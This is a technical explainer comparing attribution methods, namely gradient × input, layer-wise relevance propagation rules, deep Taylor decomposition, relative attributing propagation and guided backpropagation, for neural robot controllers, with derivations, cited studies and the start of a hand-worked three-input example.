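# Comparing attribution methods on neural robot controllers: Deep Taylor decomposition, layer-wise relevance propagation and guided backpropagation

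## What it means to attribute a motor command to sensors

An attribution method gives each input of a neural network a score for its part in one chosen output. Researchers developed most such methods for image classifiers, where the scores form a heatmap over the picture. On a robot, the output is a motor command, and the scores divide it among sensor inputs such as the camera image, joint angles and joint velocities. Researchers usually call these scores relevance. Three well-known methods, deep Taylor decomposition, layer-wise relevance propagation and guided backpropagation, all work backwards through the network from the command to the sensors, but they follow different rules and can rank the same sensors differently.

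### The controller as a function

A policy network, or controller, is a neural network that maps a robot's sensor readings to motor commands. Levine, Finn and colleagues (2015), in *End-to-End Training of Deep Visuomotor Policies*, describe one that many later studies took as a model. It runs on the PR2, a two-armed research robot, and twenty times a second it computes

(τ₁, …, τ₇) = f(image, configuration).

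Each τ is a torque, the twisting force that one motor applies at one joint of the arm. The configuration input is the robot's measurement of its own body, which here includes the joint angles, the position and orientation of the hand, and the velocities of the joints and hand. The inputs total around 200,000 numbers, nearly all pixel values. They do not include the target object's position, so a controller that still succeeds when somebody moves the target must be getting some information from the image, regardless of the attribution results.

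The function f is a stack of layers, each a row of units. A unit multiplies each input by a weight, adds the products and a constant (the bias), and passes the sum through an activation function. Training adjusts the weights and biases, about 92,000 in this network. The activation function is usually the ReLU, max(0, z), which leaves a positive sum z unchanged and turns a negative one into zero. While the sum is negative, a small change in the unit's inputs doesn't change its output. The units that output the torques have no ReLU, because it would let each motor push in only one direction.

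In the PR2 network, three layers of image filters reduce the picture to 32 points, each with a horizontal and a vertical coordinate. Two layers of 40 ReLU units then combine these 64 numbers with the configuration input, and a final set of weights produces the torques.

The gradient of a torque lists its derivatives with respect to every input. Each derivative is the rate at which the torque changes as that input changes and the others stay fixed. Software computes each derivative by multiplying the weights along every path from that input to the torque, counting a path as zero if it runs through a switched-off ReLU unit, and adding up the results.

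### What an engineer does with a ranking

A ranking of 200,000 inputs by score is too long to read line by line, so it is more useful to add up the scores by group and compare the groups' shares of the total. *Explaining the Decisions of Deep Policy Networks for Robotic Manipulations* (Kim and Choi, 2023) reports such relevance shares for simulated arms and a real arm.

Attributing motor commands to sensors can help engineers choose which sensors to use. Zhao, Lu and colleagues (2025), in *Do You Need Proprioceptive States in Visuomotor Policies?*, trained a controller to put a pen in a holder on a table 80 cm high. It succeeded in all 30 trials at that height and in none of 30 at either 72 cm or 90 cm. When they shifted the controller's reading of its own position by the difference in table height, it succeeded in all 30 trials at both heights. The controller had memorised where its hand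 should be and relied too little on where the pen was. Across their tasks, removing the configuration input (and adding wider cameras in some set-ups) raised average success from 0% to 85% at new heights and from 6% to 64% after horizontal shifts. Joint readings can still be useful, however. *VLANeXt Family* (2026) reports the best performance when the configuration input enters the part of the network that processes images and language, but worse performance when it goes directly into the part that produces actions. A large relevance share for the joint angles is therefore a reason to run a test like the table-height one, and to decide from the result whether to drop the sensor.

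Attribution can also reveal that a controller relies on an irrelevant cue. *GRAF-VLA* (Agrawal, Stefanidis and Iosifidis, 2026) gives the example of a robot that handles glassware with a high success rate in training. The rate alone cannot show whether the robot's grasp depends on the shape and position of the glass, or on a support fixture or lighting condition that happened to correlate with the glass's position. *GRAF-VLA* concerns vision-language-action models, which take a written instruction along with camera images. In these models, according to *PerturBot* (2026), an object held near the wrist camera can take the place of the target named in the instruction, and more demonstrations of the same kind can raise the success rate without fixing the fault. Levine and colleagues took precautions against a similar problem a decade earlier. They covered the PR2's left arm with cloth during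 training because its left hand held the target object, and the arm's appearance would have revealed the object's position.

Attribution can also help diagnose failures. Ahmed, Nag and colleagues (2026), in *Detecting and Explaining Robot Policy Failures from Sparse Internal Features*, point out that watching a robot fail reveals little about what went wrong inside the controller, so they study the network's internal activity. Attribution is an easier first step. If the image's share of the relevance dropped sharply just before the arm missed, the camera is a sensible place to start looking for the fault.

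### Two questions that one ranking cannot answer

Suppose a controller sends 3 newton-metres to the elbow, and an engineer wants to know how much the wrist angle mattered. The engineer could be asking how the torque would respond to a tiny change in the wrist angle, or how much of the 3 newton-metres comes from the wrist angle having its present value instead of a reference value, such as zero. Ancona, Öztireli and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Better Understanding of Gradient-Based Attribution Methods for Deep Neural Networks*, call a method local if it answers the first question and global if it answers the second.

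Their example has nothing to do with robots. A linear model predicts a person's capital in ten years from two investments:

C = 1.05·x₁ + 10·x₂.

The gradient is 1.05 for x₁ and 10 for x₂, so locally x₂ matters about ten times as much, and the next dollar should go there. If the person has $100,000 in x₁ and only $1,000 in x₂, the capital comes to $115,000, of which x₁ supplies 1.05 × 100,000 = $105,000 and x₂ supplies 10 × 1,000 = $10,000. (The paper misprints the last product as 1,000, but its total is correct.) Globally, then, x₁ matters about ten times as much. Both rankings are correct because the local one measures the effect of adding a dollar, while the global one measures how much the dollars already invested contribute to the capital.

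The global score in this example is gradient × input, the derivative multiplied by the input's value. On a robot, it can differ sharply from the local score. When an arm is at rest, its joint velocities are zero, so gradient × input scores them all as zero, even if the slightest movement would make the controller command a large torque. Comparisons between local and global methods will show disagreements like this that don't reflect the quality of either method. Kim and Choi therefore multiplied their guided-backpropagation scores by the inputs before comparing them with the other methods' scores.

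A linear model has the same gradient everywhere, but a network's gradient describes its behavior only near the current input. *Gradients of Counterfactuals* (2016) warns that an important input can have a tiny gradient when the network saturates, meaning that its output has stopped rising. Suppose a torque equals 1 − ReLU(1 − x), with x = 2. The torque is 1 and doesn't change when x moves a little, so the gradient and gradient × input are both zero. Setting x to zero would reduce the torque to 0. Occlusion replaces an input with a fixed value and measures the change in the output, so replacing x with zero gives it a score of 1, even though occlusion and gradient × input are both meant as global scores.

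"Local" and "global" have another common meaning in reinforcement learning, the training of agents by trial and reward. Saulières (2026), in *A Survey of Explainable Reinforcement Learning*, cites a usage in which a local explanation covers one action and a global explanation covers the agent's whole policy. Everything in the investment example is local by that usage.

### How a controller differs from an image classifier

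Many explanations of trained agents are heatmaps. Saulières lists 32 works that score inputs with heatmaps and 15 that use general-purpose tools, and notes that heatmaps apply only when the agent's input is an image. A controller with joint sensors falls partly outside this work, and the type of input is not the only difference.

A robot controller's inputs and outputs can be positive or negative. In image recognition, as Kim and Choi observe, all pixel values and class scores can be made positive, whereas joint readings and torques centre on zero. A negative torque is a push in the opposite direction, so an input that moves the torque from −2 to −3 lowers the number but increases the effort, and an attribution method needs a rule for which of these counts as a contribution. Agrawal and colleagues explain the sum of the squared outputs, which is never negative, and then keep only the positive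 values of gradient × input for the robot's eight state readings. This is workable, but it omits readings that held the action back.

A robot arm's controller has several outputs that act together, whereas explaining a classifier usually means explaining only the score of the winning class. For an arm with seven torques, an engineer can either read seven rankings of the sensors, one per torque, or merge them by giving each torque a weight. Kim and Choi weight each torque by how far it alone would move the hand. A different weighting, such as by energy use, could put the sensors in a different order.

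The inputs come in different units. In *Fingers as Legs*, Kazemipour, Zheng and Katzschmann (2026) list them for a robotic hand that walks on its fingers: 20 joint angles in radians, three angular velocities in radians per second, a gravity direction and the controller's 20 previous outputs without units, and for some tasks positions in metres and velocities in metres per second. A derivative per radian and a derivative per metre have no common scale. The *Survey of explainable machine learning with visual and granular methods beyond quasi-explanations* (2020) shows how arbitrary a comparison across units can be, using a step of 10 metres in one attribute and a step of 50 kilograms in another. The kilogram step is larger when counted in units of 2 metres and 5 kilograms (10 units against 5), but smaller in units of 2 metres and 25 kilograms (2 against 5).

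The usual remedy is to normalise. *Splines-Based Feature Importance in Kolmogorov-Arnold Networks* (2025) normalises the derivative-based scores to cancel the effect of units, and Kazemipour and colleagues normalise the inputs themselves, with fixed statistics from training. A simple change of unit does not affect gradient × input. If a torque rises by 2 newton-metres per radian and the joint stands at 0.5 radians, the product is 1 newton-metre. In degrees, the derivative shrinks to about 0.035 and the reading grows to about 28.6, so the product is still 1. But the product does depend on where zero lies. Normalisation commonly subtracts the average reading, and then an input at its average scores zero, however large the angle is in radians. Choosing the reference value is therefore part of defining the attribution, and engineers often do it without noticing when they prepare the data.

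Finally, unlike a classifier's label, a controller's action changes its next input. A torque moves the arm, which alters both the joint readings and the view. Levine and colleagues note that a small mistake can take the robot into situations absent from its training data, where it makes further mistakes. Kim and Park (2026), in *IMPACT-VLA*, tested how these later effects change the ranking of inputs by importance. On 30 simulated tasks, they replaced one type of input during one phase of the movement and let the robot continue to the end. They ranked inputs by the effect on final success and, separately, by the immediate change in the action. They then replaced the top-ranked inputs under each scheme and scored how much success the robot lost: 0.810 for the ranking by final success, 0.670 for the ranking by immediate change, and 0.278 for a random order. Ranking by immediate change was therefore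 far better than chance but well below ranking by final success. In 25 of the 30 tasks, the most important type of input changed from one phase to the next. Gradients and related methods describe a single instant, and averaging their results over a whole movement can hide such a change.

### No record of the true relevance

An engineer can check a torque by measuring it, but Kim and Choi write that for relevance "there is no ground truth value". They give this as their reason for using three methods.

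Dividing a motor command among sensors requires a definition of contribution, and better measurement can't determine which definition is correct. Suppose a torque equals ReLU(x₁ + x₂ − 1) and both inputs are 1, so the torque is 1. Setting either input to zero reduces the torque to zero. If we score each input by the effect of removing it, each gets a score of 1, and the scores sum to twice the torque. Giving each input a half makes the scores sum to the torque, but then neither score matches the effect of removing that input. The correct division is a matter of choice even though every number in this example is known exactly. Kim and Park could not observe true contributions in their robot runs either, so they checked their estimates on a small artificial game in which they could try every combination of inputs. Their standard for the game was the Shapley value, a reasonable but still chosen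 definition that scores an input by its average effect over all combinations of the others.

If a heatmap for a real controller highlights an empty corner of the table, the controller may be using that corner, or the attribution method may be wrong. Ancona and colleagues say attributions are hard to evaluate because errors of the model and errors of the method look alike. Remman and Lekkas (2021) had this problem in *Robotic Lever Manipulation using Hindsight Experience Replay and Shapley Additive Explanations*, which studies an arm that moves a lever. The lever's angle had the highest score, as they expected, but the arm's joint angles contributed surprisingly little. The scores alone cannot show why. The controller may hardly have used the joint angles, or their low scores may come from the method, which assumes that inputs are independent. The controller also received the distance from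 hand to lever, which overlaps with the information in the joint angles.

Human judgement is a poor substitute for the missing record. Ancona and colleagues argue that people favour the method whose heatmaps match their expectations, even if another method reflects the network more accurately. *Enhancing Visual Domain Robustness in Behaviour Cloning via Saliency-Guided Augmentation* (2026) reports that a controller without memory produced heatmaps that agreed with human intuition but was not robust to changes of background. Two controllers that use past observations coped better with new backgrounds, although their heatmaps made less sense to people.

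Researchers can only compare the methods with one another. Agreement among three methods is reassuring only to the extent that they could easily have disagreed, which depends on the rules each one uses to trace a torque back to the inputs.

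## How each method carries a torque back to the inputs

Each method starts by running the controller normally and storing the values each unit computes. It then works backwards from one torque, one layer at a time. The methods differ mainly in how they calculate each step from one layer to the previous one, so the same notation can describe them all.

Let unit i feed unit j, which lies one layer closer to the torque. Unit i outputs the number aᵢ, its activation. For a sensor, aᵢ is the reading xᵢ. If wᵢⱼ is the weight from i to j, then

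zᵢⱼ = aᵢ · wᵢⱼ

is the contribution of i to j. Unit j adds up its contributions and its bias bⱼ to get zⱼ = Σᵢ zᵢⱼ + bⱼ, and outputs aⱼ = max(0, zⱼ). The torque τ is the last of these sums, with no ReLU after it. A raised plus sign keeps a positive number and turns a negative one into zero, and a raised minus sign does the opposite. So if zᵢⱼ = −2, then zᵢⱼ⁺ = 0 and zᵢⱼ⁻ = −2. Rⱼ is the relevance of unit j. Some fractions need a second index for the units that feed j, and that index is h. Image filters also compute weighted sums, so the same formulas cover the camera image.

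### The gradient and gradient × input

Backpropagation, the standard algorithm for computing gradients, starts with the value 1 at the torque. Let gⱼ be the derivative of the torque with respect to aⱼ. The step back to unit i is

gᵢ = Σⱼ wᵢⱼ · [zⱼ > 0] · gⱼ.

The square bracket equals 1 if the condition inside it holds and 0 if it doesn't. It acts as a mask, so a ReLU unit that was off in the forward run blocks the signal on the way back. The step from the torque has no bracket because no ReLU is applied to the torque.

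At the sensors, gᵢ is the gradient ∂τ/∂xᵢ. Simonyan, Vedaldi and Zisserman (2013), in *Deep Inside Convolutional Networks*, made heatmaps for image classifiers from the absolute values of such gradients. Ancona and colleagues object that taking the absolute value hides whether an input supports or suppresses the output, which matters even more for a motor that can apply torque in either direction.

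*Methods for Interpreting and Understanding Deep Neural Networks* (Montavon, Samek and Müller, 2017) shows that squared gradient scores add up to the squared length of the gradient, which measures how steeply the output changes. The unsquared scores don't add up to the torque.

*Gradient × input*, the global score in the investment example, also takes the reading itself into account. *Interpreting the Predictions of Complex ML Models by Layer-wise Relevance Propagation* (2016) gives the intuition: a feature should count as relevant only if the network reacts to it and the feature is actually there. In symbols,

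Rᵢ = xᵢ · ∂τ/∂xᵢ.

In *Not Just a Black Box*, Shrikumar, Greenside and colleagues (2016) recommended multiplying the gradient by the input because it made heatmaps much clearer. They interpreted the product as a first-order estimate of how the output would change if the input went to zero.

The formula also follows from a Taylor expansion, which approximates a function by its value at a chosen point plus its slopes there times the distance from that point:

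τ(x) ≈ τ(x̃) + Σᵢ (∂τ/∂xᵢ at x̃) · (xᵢ − x̃ᵢ).

If the function is zero at x̃, then x̃ is a root point. The first term disappears, and each remaining term can serve as the score of one input. The approximation is usually imperfect, but Montavon, Samek and Müller point out an exception. In a ReLU network without biases, halving every input halves the output and leaves the same units switched on. We can therefore shrink the inputs almost to zero, where the output is almost zero as well, without changing any slope. With that root point, xᵢ − x̃ᵢ is just xᵢ, the terms are exactly gradient × input, and nothing is left over. The scores then have the property of conservation:

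Σᵢ Rᵢ = τ.

Real controllers have biases, which break the equality. Near the current input, the torque equals Σᵢ xᵢgᵢ + c, where c is the sum of the biases of all active units, each multiplied by the torque's gradient with respect to that bias. If the torque is 3 newton-metres and c is 2, the sensor scores sum to 1, and any relevance shares computed from them describe only that part of the torque.

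### Layer-wise relevance propagation

Bach, Binder and colleagues (2015), in *On Pixel-Wise Explanations for Non-Linear Classifier Decisions by Layer-Wise Relevance Propagation*, wanted human experts to be able to check a classifier's decision. Their idea was to divide the output among the pixels, with positive scores for evidence in favour and negative scores for evidence against. Instead of a single formula, they set out constraints that any acceptable division must satisfy. Each unit j passes an amount Rᵢ←ⱼ to each unit i that feeds it. The amounts that leave a unit must sum to its relevance, and a unit's relevance is the sum of what it receives:

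Σᵢ Rᵢ←ⱼ = Rⱼ and Rᵢ = Σⱼ Rᵢ←ⱼ.

The procedure starts by giving the output unit a relevance equal to the output, here τ. If every step meets both conditions, the relevance in each layer sums to τ, including in the sensor layer. Montavon, Samek and Müller compare this to electric current, where what flows into a junction must flow out.

Many different sets of scores satisfy conservation, and some are misleading. Bach and colleagues give an example with a linear classifier, whose output is a sum of terms, one per input. If we divide the output in proportion to the absolute size of each term, the scores add up to the output, but every score has the same sign as the output. An input that pulled the output down then appears to have helped raise it.

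Their **basic rule** avoids this by dividing relevance in proportion to the signed contributions:

Rᵢ←ⱼ = (zᵢⱼ / zⱼ) · Rⱼ.

At the output, where Rⱼ and zⱼ are both τ, each unit receives its own contribution. Further back, a unit whose contribution has the opposite sign to zⱼ receives a share with the opposite sign to Rⱼ. Because zⱼ includes the bias, the amounts passed on sum to Rⱼ · (1 − bⱼ/zⱼ), and the rest is assigned to the bias. Bach and colleagues allow the bias's share to be redistributed to the inputs if an application needs an exact total. Shrikumar and colleagues proved that, on a ReLU network, the rule with the bias included in zⱼ gives the same scores as gradient × input.

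The division becomes unstable when large contributions nearly cancel. Suppose that a unit receives contributions of 100 and −99, so zⱼ = 1. The basic rule then passes on 100 times the unit's relevance to one input and −99 times to the other. The **epsilon rule** limits this by adding a small positive constant ε to the size of the denominator:

Rᵢ←ⱼ = zᵢⱼ / (zⱼ + ε · sign(zⱼ)) · Rⱼ,

where sign(zⱼ) is 1 for zero and positive sums and −1 for negative ones. With ε = 1, the two factors in the example fall to 50 and −49.5. They now sum to one half instead of 1, so the constant has absorbed half of the unit's relevance. A very large ε absorbs nearly all of it.

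The **alpha-beta rule** stabilises the division differently, by normalising the positive and negative contributions separately:

Rᵢ←ⱼ = (α · zᵢⱼ⁺ / Σₕ zₕⱼ⁺ − β · zᵢⱼ⁻ / Σₕ zₕⱼ⁻) · Rⱼ, with α − β = 1.

Both fractions are positive, because the second divides one negative number by another. So if Rⱼ is positive, inputs that raise zⱼ gain relevance and inputs that lower it lose relevance. The settings α and β control how large the losses are relative to the gains. With the common choice of α = 2 and β = 1, the gains add up to 2Rⱼ and the losses to Rⱼ, leaving a total of Rⱼ. This total is exact only if the unit has both positive and negative contributions and the denominators include no bias. A unit with only positive contributions would pass on 2Rⱼ.

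The original paper by Bach and colleagues has a plus sign in front of β and the condition α + β = 1, which gives the same formula with the sign of β reversed. In its example, α = β = ½, contributions that lower zⱼ receive positive relevance. The later convention rules this out by requiring β to be zero or above.

LRP is a family of rules, so researchers who report "LRP scores" have to specify which rule they used. In *Layer-Wise Relevance Propagation*, Montavon, Binder and colleagues (2019) choose the rule separately for each layer.

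### Deep Taylor decomposition

At first, researchers chose among these rules, and set ε, α and β, mostly by which choices produced good heatmaps. Montavon, Bach and colleagues (2015), in *Explaining NonLinear Classification Decisions with Deep Taylor Decomposition*, looked for a theoretical reason to prefer one rule. They wanted scores to be "consistent", meaning that they sum to the output and are never negative.

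Requiring positive scores means assuming that no input reduces the output. Ancona and colleagues found this assumption did not hold for their image and text tasks. It is also doubtful for a robot arm, where a velocity reading may reduce a torque and so stop the arm from overshooting.

Consistency is also a weak requirement. Montavon and colleagues note that we could meet it by spreading the output evenly over all inputs, or by giving it all to the first pixel. On the PR2 controller, where nearly all the inputs are pixels, an even spread would give the image a share of almost 100%, even if the controller didn't use the camera. We therefore have to justify a set of scores by how the method derives them.

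Montavon and colleagues derive their propagation rule from the Taylor expansion. Expanding the whole network at once requires a root point close to the actual input. For a network that detects buildings, this could be the same photograph with the building blurred out. Finding the nearest root point takes a slow search that may fail, so they expand one unit at a time, since root points are easy to find for a single ReLU unit. For a hidden unit with only non-negative inputs, the derivation has five steps.

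1. **Write the relevance as a function.** Suppose that the relevance of unit j equals its activation, so Rⱼ = max(0, Σᵢ aᵢwᵢⱼ + bⱼ), with all aᵢ ≥ 0 and bⱼ ≤ 0. If the unit is off, Rⱼ is zero and there is nothing to pass on. The remaining steps concern a unit that is on.

2. **Expand around a root point ã.** While the unit is on, its output is a linear function of its inputs, with slopes wᵢⱼ. The expansion up to the point where the output reaches zero is therefore exact: Rⱼ = Σᵢ wᵢⱼ(aᵢ − ãᵢ). Each term is the amount Rᵢ←ⱼ that goes to input i.

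3. **Search for the root along a line.** Let ã = a + t·v, where v is a direction that we still have to choose and t is how far we go. Setting Σᵢ ãᵢwᵢⱼ + bⱼ to zero and solving for t gives aᵢ − ãᵢ = vᵢRⱼ / Σₕ vₕwₕⱼ. Substituting this into step 2 gives a general formula:

   Rᵢ←ⱼ = (vᵢwᵢⱼ / Σₕ vₕwₕⱼ) · Rⱼ.

4. **Choose the segment.** One end is the actual input a. At the other end, inputs with negative weights keep their values and all other inputs are zero. The sum there is Σᵢ aᵢwᵢⱼ⁻ + bⱼ, which has no positive term, so the unit outputs zero. Somewhere between the two ends the sum must fall to zero, and that point is the nearest root on the segment.

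5. **Read off the rule.** Along this segment, only inputs with positive weights change. So vᵢ is aᵢ if wᵢⱼ is positive and zero if it is negative, which makes vᵢwᵢⱼ equal to aᵢwᵢⱼ⁺. The result is the **z+ rule**:

   Rᵢ←ⱼ = (aᵢwᵢⱼ⁺ / Σₕ aₕwₕⱼ⁺) · Rⱼ.

The fractions are nonnegative and sum to 1, so the rule conserves relevance. If a unit has no positive contributions, the denominator is zero, but with bⱼ ≤ 0 such a unit is off and has no relevance to divide. Trained networks also have positive biases. Montavon and colleagues treat each of these as an extra unit and add it to the denominator, so part of the relevance ends up on biases and never reaches the sensors.

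The z+ rule is the alpha-beta rule with α = 1 and β = 0, as long as the inputs to the unit are non-negative, because aᵢwᵢⱼ⁺ then equals zᵢⱼ⁺. With a negative input, such as aᵢ = −1 with wᵢⱼ = −2, the alpha-beta rule uses zᵢⱼ⁺ = 2, while the z+ rule uses aᵢwᵢⱼ⁺ = 0. The outputs of ReLU units are never negative, so the two rules coincide in the hidden layers of a controller, but not where it takes in normalised joint readings, which can be negative.

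Sixt, Granz and Landgraf (2020), in *When Explanations Lie*, observe that the z+ rule uses no ReLU mask, unlike the gradient. The rule doesn't need one because a unit that is off has zero activation, so it contributes nothing to the next layer and gets no relevance from it.

Step 1 assumed that the unit's relevance equals its activation. This holds in the simple network that Montavon and colleagues start from, where the output just adds up the hidden units. In a deeper network, the layers above also affect the relevance. If those layers use the z+ rule, then

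Rⱼ = aⱼ · cⱼ, where cⱼ = Σₖ (wⱼₖ⁺Rₖ / Σₕ aₕwₕₖ⁺)

and k runs over the units that j feeds. Montavon and colleagues treat cⱼ as a constant, on the grounds that it depends only weakly on the activations below. The derivation then goes through unchanged, with everything multiplied by cⱼ. This shortcut requires the z+ rule in every layer except the first. They also tried training a small additional model to predict each unit's relevance from the activations beneath it, which takes more work and conserves relevance only approximately.

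#### Rules for the sensor layer

Sensor readings can be negative, so the first layer needs a different rule. Each alternative rule is derived from the general formula in step 3 by choosing another direction v.

- The **w² rule** is for inputs that can take any value. It moves along the gradient, vᵢ = wᵢⱼ, which gives Rᵢ←ⱼ = (wᵢⱼ² / Σₕ wₕⱼ²) · Rⱼ. The reading itself does not appear in the fraction.
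- The **zB rule** is for inputs with a lowest possible value lᵢ ≤ 0 and a highest possible value hᵢ ≥ 0, such as pixels or joints with mechanical stops. The far end of its segment sets each input to whichever limit lowers zⱼ most. The numerator becomes zᵢⱼ − lᵢwᵢⱼ⁺ − hᵢwᵢⱼ⁻, and the denominator is the sum of these terms over all the inputs.
- The **z rule** moves straight towards zero, vᵢ = xᵢ, and gives zᵢⱼ / Σₕ zₕⱼ. This is the basic LRP rule with the bias left out of the denominator. Unlike the w² and zB rules, it can return negative scores.

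The choice of rule can change the ranking of a robot's sensors. For example, the z rule and gradient × input both give no relevance to a joint velocity of zero. The zB rule uses the reading's distance from one of its limits, so it gives a zero velocity a positive share of the relevance from any relevant unit that the velocity feeds with a non-zero weight. The w² rule also gives it a positive share, which would be the same at full speed if the relevance of the units above stayed the same.

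Montavon and colleagues checked conservation on a network with one hidden layer whose input was an image of two handwritten digits side by side. They trained it to output 100 if one of the digits was a 0, 1, 2 or 3, and 0 otherwise. The average gap between the output and the sum of the pixel scores was 24.5 when they expanded the whole network around a nearby root, and 0.0 for the w² and zB rules. Among the LRP rules, the gap was 0.0 with α = 1 and β = 0, 1.3 with α = 2 and β = 1, and 32.0 for the epsilon rule with ε = 10. With a second hidden layer, the gap was 0.0 when they treated cⱼ as a constant and 6.0 with the trained relevance model. The zeros confirm the algebra but don't show that the relevance landed on the right pixels, because the fractions sum to 1 by design.

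#### Negative torques

Deep Taylor decomposition assumes that the output is zero or positive, but a torque τ can be negative. Suppose τ is −3, with one hidden unit contributing +1 and another −4. The z+ rule keeps only the positive contribution, so it assigns the entire −3 to the first unit, which opposed the torque. Reversing the signs of the final weights and bias fixes this by making −τ the output to explain. The contributions become −1 and +4, and the second unit receives all of the relevance. The basic LRP rule and gradient × input don't need this step, because explaining −τ only reverses the sign of every score.

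### Relative attributing propagation

*Relative Attributing Propagation* (Nam, Gur and colleagues, 2019; presented at AAAI 2020) starts from a weakness of the alpha-beta rule, which can give a unit a score near zero even when it has large positive and negative effects. In one example, Nam and colleagues traced positive and negative relevance separately through an image classifier for a photograph of a dog, and both landed on the same parts of the animal. Combining the two cancelled most of the relevance there and left a speckle of positive and negative pixels.

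RAP, a four-step algorithm, ranks units by the size of their influence, regardless of its direction. A positive score is meant to mark a unit as important, and a negative score to mark it as unimportant.

1. **Start at the output.** Let k be the output unit. Each unit i in the last hidden layer gets its actual contribution, scaled up or down to share out the output's bias:

   Rᵢ = zᵢₖ · (Rₖ + bₖ) / Rₖ.

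   (The scores sum to the output if Rₖ stands for its value before the bias.) RAP then replaces every score with its absolute value and rescales them all to restore the total:

   R′ᵢ = |Rᵢ| · Σₕ Rₕ / Σₕ |Rₕ|.

   If the output is positive, all the scores are now positive or zero. This replacement happens only once, in this layer.

2. **Pass relevance to both kinds of contributor.** In every hidden layer below, unit j divides its whole relevance among its positive contributions, as in the z+ rule. It also divides an extra amount νⱼ among its negative contributions:

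   νⱼ = Rⱼ · Σₕ |zₕⱼ⁻| / Σₕ |zₕⱼ|,

   Sᵢ = Σⱼ (zᵢⱼ⁺ / Σₕ zₕⱼ⁺ · Rⱼ + zᵢⱼ⁻ / Σₕ zₕⱼ⁻ · νⱼ).

   The extra amount is larger when negative contributions make up more of the unit's total activity.

3. **Subtract the excess evenly.** The scores Sᵢ now sum to too much, by Σⱼ νⱼ. If Γ is the number of active units in the layer, RAP subtracts the same amount from each of them:

   Rᵢ = Sᵢ − (Σⱼ νⱼ) / Γ.

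   This restores conservation and pushes the units with the smallest scores below zero. Units that are off stay at zero.

4. **Finish with the zB rule** at the input layer, using the lowest and highest values in the input image as the limits.

A negative RAP score means something different from a negative LRP score. If a joint velocity strongly opposes a torque, the basic LRP rule tends to give it a score with the opposite sign to the torque. RAP can give it a large score with the same sign as the torque, because a strong negative contribution receives relevance in step 2. RAP can then give the opposite sign only to inputs that hardly matter. Comparing the signs of the two methods' scores would therefore be a mistake, but comparing which inputs have large scores may still be useful.

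RAP treats a torque of −3 much like one of +3. Explaining −τ instead of the torque τ reverses the sign of every score but leaves its magnitude unchanged, so for a negative torque, the most influential inputs have the most negative scores.

### Guided backpropagation

Springenberg, Dosovitskiy and colleagues (2014) devised guided backpropagation to visualise what the higher layers of an image classifier had learned, not to divide an output among the inputs. Their classifier, described in *Striving for Simplicity*, had no max-pooling, a common operation that keeps only the largest value in each small patch.

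The existing tool was the deconvolution network, or deconvnet, introduced by Zeiler and Fergus (2013) in *Visualizing and Understanding Convolutional Networks*. It runs a classifier's operations in reverse, from a chosen unit back to the pixels, to show which pattern in the picture activated that unit. At each layer it undoes the pooling, sets negative values to zero and applies the filters backwards. Undoing the pooling requires a record from the forward run of where the largest value in each pooling region was. A network without pooling has no such record, and Springenberg and colleagues found that the deconvnet then gave no recognisable picture for higher layers. They explain that a unit in a high layer responds to many different patterns, so a useful reconstruction must depend on the particular image.

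*A Taxonomy and Library for Visualizing Learned Features in Convolutional Neural Networks* (2016) locates the main differences between these methods in how they pass a signal back through a ReLU unit. Ordinary backpropagation takes its mask from the forward run and blocks units that were off. The deconvnet takes its mask from the returning signal and blocks negative values. Let gⱼ be the signal that arrives at unit j from above, and sⱼ the part that gets through:

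- backpropagation: sⱼ = [zⱼ > 0] · gⱼ
- deconvnet: sⱼ = [gⱼ > 0] · gⱼ
- guided backpropagation: sⱼ = [zⱼ > 0] · [gⱼ > 0] · gⱼ

In all three cases the signal continues to the layer below as gᵢ = Σⱼ wᵢⱼsⱼ. Guided backpropagation applies both masks, so it blocks a unit if either mask would. The forward mask makes the result depend on the image, as the pooling record did for the deconvnet. The backward mask removes units that would lower the activation of the unit under study. Springenberg and colleagues report that guided backpropagation gives sharper pictures than the deconvnet, and that its pictures are equally good with and without the pooling record. They also state that the result is not a true gradient. Once the backward mask has removed part of the signal, gᵢ no longer measures how fast the output changes.

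The z+ rule removes each negative contribution before summing. Guided backpropagation first sums the signals that reach a unit, including those that arrive through negative weights, and blocks the result only if it is negative. A unit that raises the torque through one path and lowers it through another can therefore still pass back a reduced signal. The sensor inputs have no ReLU, so their sums are not filtered and their scores can be negative.

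For a controller, the backward mask has the same problem with negative torques as the z+ rule. The hidden units that produce a negative torque have negative gradients, so guided backpropagation started from τ blocks them in the first step and traces the units that oppose the motion. Starting from −τ avoids this.

Guided backpropagation's scores have no fixed total either. Montavon, Samek and Müller say that guided backpropagation and the deconvnet produce interpretable patterns without decomposing the output. Kim and Choi multiplied the scores by the inputs, which gives the scores the same units as the torque but doesn't make them sum to it.

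### The rules side by side

Relevance shares depend on two of these properties, conservation and sign. If the scores are all positive and sum to the torque, each group's share is the percentage of the torque attributed to it. With signed scores, the image might receive +5 and the joint readings −4 for a torque of 1 newton-metre, which makes the shares 500% and −400%. Taking absolute values first keeps the shares between 0 and 100%, but they are then percentages of the total size of the scores, not of the torque.

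The table holds for a positive torque and ReLU hidden layers. The w² and zB rules apply only to the sensor layer, and the layers above it use the z+ rule.

| Method | What it drops | Normalises at each unit? | Scores sum to the torque? | Negative scores possible? | Multiplies by the input? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient | Paths through inactive units; the size of the reading | No | No | Yes | No |
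| Gradient × input | Paths through inactive units; the part due to biases | No | Only without biases | Yes | Yes |
| LRP, basic rule | The part due to biases | Yes, by the total zⱼ | Only without biases | Yes | Yes |
| LRP, epsilon rule | The part due to biases and to ε | Yes, by zⱼ enlarged by ε | No | Yes | Yes |
| LRP, alpha-beta rule with β > 0 | Any part due to biases | Yes, positive and negative contributions separately | Only without biases, and if units have contributions of both signs | Yes | Yes |
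| DTD, z+ rule | All negative contributions | Yes, by the positive contributions | Yes, if no bias is positive | No, for non-negative inputs | Yes |
| DTD, w² rule | The reading and the sign of its weight | Yes | Yes, if no bias is positive | No | No |
| DTD, zB rule | The difference between raising and lowering zⱼ | Yes | Yes, if no bias is positive | No | Uses the distance from a limit |
| RAP | The direction of each influence | Yes, followed by an even subtraction | Yes | Yes, for weak influence | In hidden layers; at the sensors, uses the distance from a limit |
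| GBP | Inactive units and units with a negative returning signal | No | No | Yes | Only as an added step |

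## A three-input controller worked by hand

A controller with three inputs is small enough to calculate every score by hand and trace each disagreement to a particular step. The invented one below drives a single joint. It receives the joint position q, the joint velocity v and one image feature p, such as a coordinate of the target in the picture. All three currently equal 1. Three ReLU units feed the torque τ, and there are no biases:

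- h₁ = ReLU(4p) = 4
- h₂ = ReLU(5v − 3p) = 2
- h₃ = ReLU(3q) = 3
- τ = h₁ + h₂ − h₃ = 4 + 2 − 3 = 3

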